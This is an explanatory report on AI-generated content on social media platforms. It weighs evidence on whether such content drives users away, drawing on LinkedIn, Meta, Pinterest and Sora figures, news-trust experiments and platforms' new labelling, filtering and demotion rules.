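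Readers may be worse off when authors use AI, because they have more text to read and fewer sources to follow up. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores wrote 173 words per post and included a link in 12% of their posts, compared with 144 words and 33% for the fifth with the lowest scores. But AI may also let people post who would otherwise struggle to write well, which benefits readers if the posts are useful. Compared with the US and the UK, average AI scores were higher in Pakistan and India, where some authors may be using AI to write in a second language.

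The incentive also depends on how a platform distributes posts. TikTok often recommends videos by people the viewer doesn't follow, so a single video can reach many people even if its creator has no followers. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) suggests that this may make AI imagery more profitable there than on Instagram. Someone who can produce 50 videos a day needs only one to become popular, and loses little if viewers skip the rest.

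AI posts have continued to spread on LinkedIn since the study's data ended. According to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), the AI share of posts seen by users of GPTZero's browser extension rose from about 30% in March 2026 to 42% in July. One user, a software engineer, told Bloomberg he doesn't open posts the tool flags. If many readers did the same, authors would gain less from using AI, but people whose own writing the tool wrongly flagged would also lose readers.

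## Whether people use platforms less, and what platforms have changed

Meta and Pinterest both reported growing audiences in autumn 2026, and there is little evidence that AI content has driven people away from either. Complaints about AI content seem to have had more effect on the platforms' rules. Several platforms now recommend less AI content or pay less for it, although some of the same companies still promote AI tools.

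### What would count as evidence

One software engineer skips the LinkedIn posts that his detector flags as AI-generated, but he still uses LinkedIn. To show that AI content drives people away from a platform, researchers would need to find that people visit less often, spend less time there or close their accounts after seeing more of it. They would also need to rule out other causes.

People use platforms less for many reasons other than AI-generated content, such as changing jobs, getting bored or following their friends to a newer app. In August 2026, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, as Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Meta agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. If Instagram's audience shrinks in 2027, the settlement could be part of the reason.

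Timing alone is weak evidence that AI content drives people away, because it has been spreading for several years and many other things have changed over the same period. The best test would be for a platform to show fewer AI posts to a random group of users for several months and compare their visits with everyone else's. If 5% of users normally quit within five months and AI content raised this to 5.5%, the platform would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily do this, but academics would find it difficult without the company's help.

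### User numbers and time spent

In the third quarter of 2026, an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps, 3% more than a year earlier. The total includes anyone who uses Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp, so someone who quits Instagram but keeps using WhatsApp is still counted. A fall in the use of Instagram's feed might therefore not show up in the total.

The total also combines arrivals and departures. If 70 million people had left because of AI slop and about 175 million others had joined, Meta would still have reported growth of 3%. The figure does rule out a mass departure from Meta's apps as a whole, unless even more people joined at the same time.

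Pinterest is a useful case because people go there mainly for pictures, which AI can produce in bulk. It had 661 million monthly users in the third quarter, 21 million more than in the second (Hutchinson, 2026, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*). Outside the US and Europe, it added 17 million. Pinterest also reported more searching, saving and clicking in the US and Canada.

Europe is the exception, as Pinterest's user numbers there had stagnated and even declined over the previous year before starting to grow again. AI images could have contributed to the decline, but they aren't a specifically European problem, and the recovery came while they were still spreading elsewhere. The recovery could equally be due to a setting Pinterest had added that shows users fewer AI images, but the user numbers aren't enough to confirm or rule out either explanation.

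Gen Z makes up 57% of Pinterest's audience. In Sprout Social's survey, Gen Z was also the generation most likely to have dropped an account over content that felt like slop. The two facts are compatible, since muting a few accounts may make an app bearable enough to keep using.

Monthly user numbers are a crude measure, because a person who used to open Pinterest every day and now opens it once a month is still counted as a user. Time spent would show the change, but Meta's figures for it are older. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said its recommendation systems had increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, its text-based app. Time spent on Instagram videos had risen by more than 30% in a year.

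These figures make a large drop in use of Meta's feeds in 2025 unlikely, but they don't cover 2026. The first two may also measure only the time that better recommendations added, not the change in total time. Some of the extra time people spent on Instagram videos could be time they previously spent looking at photographs. And people don't necessarily like a feed more because they spend longer on it, since they might have to scroll past more AI videos to find one they want to watch.

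LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered users, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026). That number doesn't show whether people use LinkedIn less, because people rarely close an account they have stopped using. Growth at Meta and Pinterest also doesn't show that every other platform is growing.

A platform that fails to recognise automated accounts could report more activity while people are leaving. Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, attributed 61.9% of the requests it measured in late August 2026 to bots. Most of this traffic has nothing to do with social media accounts, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many of Meta's or Pinterest's users are real.

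Digg, a smaller platform for sharing links, closed its app and laid off staff in March 2026, partly because of bots. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said it needed time to deal with bot spam that had got out of control. Spammers had noticed that links on Digg could still improve a website's position in Google's search results, and they arrived within hours of the test version's launch. This is evidence that automated posting can overwhelm a new site with few established users, but much weaker evidence that people abandon large platforms because they dislike the AI posts there.

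### Feeds made only of AI video

OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people make short videos, often starring themselves or their friends, and watch other people's. It reached the top of the US App Store, but interest soon faded, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The table uses estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures, quoted by Engadget, IBTimes UK and ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success*. The December total is calculated from the January total and the percentage fall.

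| Month | New downloads of Sora | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 3 million | Not given |
| December 2025 | About 2.2 million | −32% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | −45% |
| February 2026 | About 1.1 million | About −8% |

Falling downloads don't show that people stopped using Sora. Downloads count new installations, which usually fall once the keenest people have installed an app. If nobody had deleted Sora, its audience would have grown by more than 7 million over these four months, even as monthly downloads fell by almost two-thirds. A better measure would be retention, the share of people who still use an app some weeks after installing it.

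Spending in the Sora app also fell, from $540,000 in December to $367,000 in January. This is closer to a measure of use, but it excludes people who used the app without paying.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website were due to shut on 26 April, and the interface that let other companies' software use the model on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). It was also cutting unprofitable products ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The closure doesn't show that the public rejected AI video, because these reasons could have been enough for OpenAI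 to close a modestly popular app, although a more popular one might have survived.

Meta gave a more encouraging account of Vibes, its feed of AI videos. In October 2025, soon after the launch, its managers said that retention looked good and that use was growing every week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. "Good" is hard to interpret without a number, and use in an app's first weeks is a poor guide to long-term use.

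Meta also said that people had created more than 20 billion images with its AI tools, and that they were making over ten times as much media in the app as before Vibes. Those numbers measure people's interest in making media, and people can make a lot of it without wanting to look at anyone else's.

Even if both apps failed completely, that would be weak evidence about Instagram or TikTok. People need a reason to install an app that offers only AI videos, and a reason to return to it. Instagram users already have their friends, the creators they follow and perhaps their customers there. They can skip an AI video and see something else a second later, and if the recommendation system works well, they will see fewer such videos over time.

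Sora's downloads may have fallen only because people who liked its videos saw no need for a separate app. Makers can post the same clips on TikTok, where a much larger audience will see them. Even huge success for Vibes would not have shown that Instagram users welcome AI videos between their friends' posts, because people who open Vibes have chosen to watch AI videos.

### Experiments that measure use

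Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, but the most relevant ones concern news. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 UK adults saw the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some photographs had a credit and some AI images had a label. On average, the type of image made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter.

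Participants were also poor at remembering where the picture had come from, which may help explain the result. Seeing a single image is also very different from seeing months of AI posts, and a reader who tolerates one AI illustration might still cancel after seeing many.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that followed people for much longer. It tested what happens when readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, learn how hard it is to recognise AI images. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which has an interest in the results.

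In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes, assigned at random. The first quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI image, and asked which was AI-generated. Readers could answer "left", "right", "both" or "none", so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They got 28% right. The other quiz paired the same real photographs with the unaltered originals of the AI images and asked which countries the photographs came from. Readers got 88% right.

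The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every news source and platform the researchers asked about, including Instagram, TikTok and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The average fall was small, about 0.05 standard deviations, although Campante and colleagues (2025) reported 0.1 in the earlier version.

Yet these readers used the newspaper more, even though their trust in it had fallen slightly. The researchers could match about 6,000 of them to records of their visits and subscriptions.

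| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Daily visits over the next 3 days | +2.5% |
| Daily visits over the next 14 days | About +1.5% |
| Share still subscribed after 2 months | +0.4 percentage points (not statistically significant) |
| Share still subscribed after 5 months | +1.1 percentage points |

Cancellations within five months fell by almost a third, but only about 4% of subscribers would otherwise have cancelled, so the difference was about 35 people in a group of roughly 3,000. The increase in visits came mostly from people who already read the newspaper a lot, and it shrank within two weeks.

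The AI quiz was also much harder than the geography quiz, and struggling with any quiz might make people value a newspaper more. Campante and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Readers who found the geography quiz hard didn't behave differently from those who found it easy. The results were also similar when they compared the AI group with readers who had taken neither quiz, though people who decline a quiz may differ from those who accept. In a smaller survey of different people a year later, the AI quiz had no detectable effect on concern about misinformation.

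Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how trust can fall while use rises. In the model, readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less reliable. But a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less reliability than its competitors, so it becomes more valuable by comparison. Readers may therefore use it more even though they trust it less.

Under the model, fakes could have the opposite effect on social media use. Readers rated their trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.9 out of 3, compared with about 0.8 for Instagram and 0.3 for TikTok. If fakes make people turn to the sources they trust most, they may spend more time on the newspaper and less on the platforms. The experiment recorded visits only to the newspaper's own pages, so it can't show whether this happened. It also changed what readers knew about AI images, not how many they saw.

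The result shows that a fall in trust doesn't necessarily lead to a fall in use, at least for a newspaper whose subscribers think highly of it.

The evidence is far from showing whether AI-generated content makes people use social media less. For example, in an experiment on discussion groups, Møller and colleagues randomly varied which AI writing tools people had on a custom-built site. Participants thought less of some of the resulting discussions. But they had agreed to take part in a short session and had no established habit of using the site, so their behaviour can't show whether they would have come back the next day.

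### Reports and demotion on LinkedIn

LinkedIn has published some of the most specific data on what happened after a platform tried to limit AI content. In July 2026, its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, announced a "seems like AI slop" button that members can use to report posts. More than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks, according to Rogelberg. Srinivasan also reported a 40% drop over a few weeks in how often members saw posts that LinkedIn classifies as AI slop.

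A million people is a lot for a new button, although it is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's registered users and must be a higher share of active ones. Clicking takes almost no effort, and people who have given up on LinkedIn have little reason to help clean it up. The number is therefore evidence that many people were annoyed enough to complain, but not that they were thinking of leaving.

Many of the reports will also be wrong about whether AI wrote a post, because ordinary readers often suspect AI when a person wrote a short post. Collecting several reports on each post wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because readers share wrong ideas about how AI writes. Many readers could wrongly report a person who writes in a stiff, formal style.

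This matters less if LinkedIn treats a click as a complaint about quality. A dull, formulaic post may deserve less prominence whoever wrote it, and readers can tell whether a post bored them. But then the button's name is misleading, and an author who loses readers because of those clicks may reasonably feel accused.

The 40% fall is harder to assess, because LinkedIn both defines slop and measures how often members see it. AI posts that its classifier misses aren't counted. If users learned to edit their chatbot's text until it passed, measured slop would fall while the feed stayed much the same. Detector companies with browser extensions could check the claim by comparing the AI share of their customers' LinkedIn feeds before and after the change.

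LinkedIn also plans to replace "enhance your post", its AI tool that rewrites a member's draft, with a feature that only proofreads. Members who want a complete rewrite would have to use a chatbot elsewhere. That is easy to do, so the change may do more to show what LinkedIn approves of than to reduce AI writing.

### Filters and limits on recommendations

Other platforms have chosen different methods, many of which Social Media Today listed in August 2026. The table also includes Substack's new tool, which Rogelberg describes, and the rules Meta announced in December, which Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

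| Platform | Change | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | Stops recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed | Who sees the video |
| Pinterest | Lets users limit AI content in their feeds | One user's feed |
| YouTube | Limits earnings from AI copies of other creators' work | The uploader's income |
| X | Limits earnings from AI deepfakes | The uploader's income |
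| Reddit | Acts against AI spam more often | Spam posts and accounts |
| Substack | Lets readers scan posts and comments with Pangram's detector | What readers know |
| Facebook and Instagram | Limit the reach of realistic AI content without a label | Who sees the post |

Snapchat's rule is one of the strictest because it excludes all wholly AI-generated videos from Spotlight, whatever their quality and whether or not they are labelled. But the word "wholly" leaves room for AI-assisted videos, so someone could try adding a few seconds of real footage to stay in Spotlight.

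Pinterest leaves the choice to users, which suits an audience that disagrees about AI. TikTok announced a similar control in November 2025, a slider that makes AI content appear more or less often. These settings could help people like the Reddit users who had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, but only if the platform can recognise AI content.

Indicator's audit gives a rough idea of how well such filters might work. In March 2026, Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI test posts and TikTok about 33%. If a filter removed exactly the posts that the platform labels, a person with 30 AI posts in her feed would still see about 10 on Pinterest and 20 on TikTok. The filters may use better detection than the labels do. They could also hide real photographs by mistake without the user knowing.

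YouTube and X focus on uploaders' earnings. This makes sense for uploaders who produce videos in bulk for advertising income, since the videos may not be worth making if they earn nothing. It does much less to stop someone who posts a fake video for political reasons or to sell a product. *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content* (Michelle, 2026) describes the closer scrutiny as pressure on businesses and creators to be open about their use of AI.

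### Meta's penalty for missing labels

On 2 December 2026, Meta extended its disclosure rule to images, so people who post realistic AI images, video or audio on Facebook and Instagram must now label them. If Meta detects an unlabelled post of this kind, it limits the post's reach and tells the creator, who can restore the post's eligibility for recommendations by disclosing the AI use, or ask for a review if they think Meta made a mistake. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta will also stop recommending it to new accounts.

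The rule exempts images with only minimal edits, as well as obviously unreal content, such as a popular genre of animated dramas about quarrelling fruit that Harrison Dupré gives as an example. It addresses deception rather than quality or quantity, so many of the videos that people call slop will remain as visible as before.

Creators have had a reason to hide their use of AI, and Meta's penalty removes it only if Meta catches enough unlabelled posts. Suppose a creator would lose 7.5% of her engagement by disclosing, about as much as on TikTok, and half of it if Meta caught her without a label. On a single post, she would still lose less on average by hiding the AI if the chance of getting caught were below 15%. In Indicator's March audit, Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images. The penalty for repeat offenders makes hiding riskier for someone who posts every day, and Meta may have improved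 its detection since March, but Harrison Dupré is right to doubt whether enforcement will match the announcement.

### Whether the backlash has had an impact

In August 2026, Wired reported that the backlash against slop was having an effect. AInauten's summary, *The AI Slop Backlash Is Actually Having an Impact*, cites the growing number of platforms introducing tools and policies to detect, label or remove AI content. The changes at LinkedIn, Snapchat, Pinterest and Meta support this. They are evidence that the backlash has affected companies' policies, but they don't show whether people use the platforms less.

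It is also hard to know how much of the change is due to users' complaints. The European Union's labelling duties took effect that same summer, on 2 August 2026. Spam is expensive to store and moderate, and advertisers may not want to appear beside it. Platforms could have introduced most of these measures for these reasons alone.

The clearest response to complaints came in July 2026, when Meta withdrew an Instagram tool that let people generate images by mentioning someone's public account. Meta admitted that the tool had "missed the mark", according to *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (Miller, 2026). But the dispute was about using other people's accounts as material for AI images, so even someone who enjoys AI videos could object. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a wider pattern, in which companies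 withdrew AI features within days and platforms turned against slop that their own tools had helped create.

Social Media Today concludes that platforms overestimated how much their audiences wanted AI features, and predicts that some platform will inevitably ban AI content completely. It cites a Mashable report that MySpace, a social network popular in the 2000s, is considering a relaunch with such a ban. A platform like this would test whether people prefer a feed without AI enough to move to it. It would need a way to enforce the ban, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human posts would do far more harm there than on a site that only labels posts.

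Meta's plans still depend on AI content. On a 2025 earnings call, it told investors that improvements in its recommendation systems would become more valuable as AI-created content grew. In August 2026 it launched Muse, a personal AI agent, and by October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. Meta's third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, so the company has had little financial reason to stop promoting AI, whatever users think of the AI posts in their feeds.
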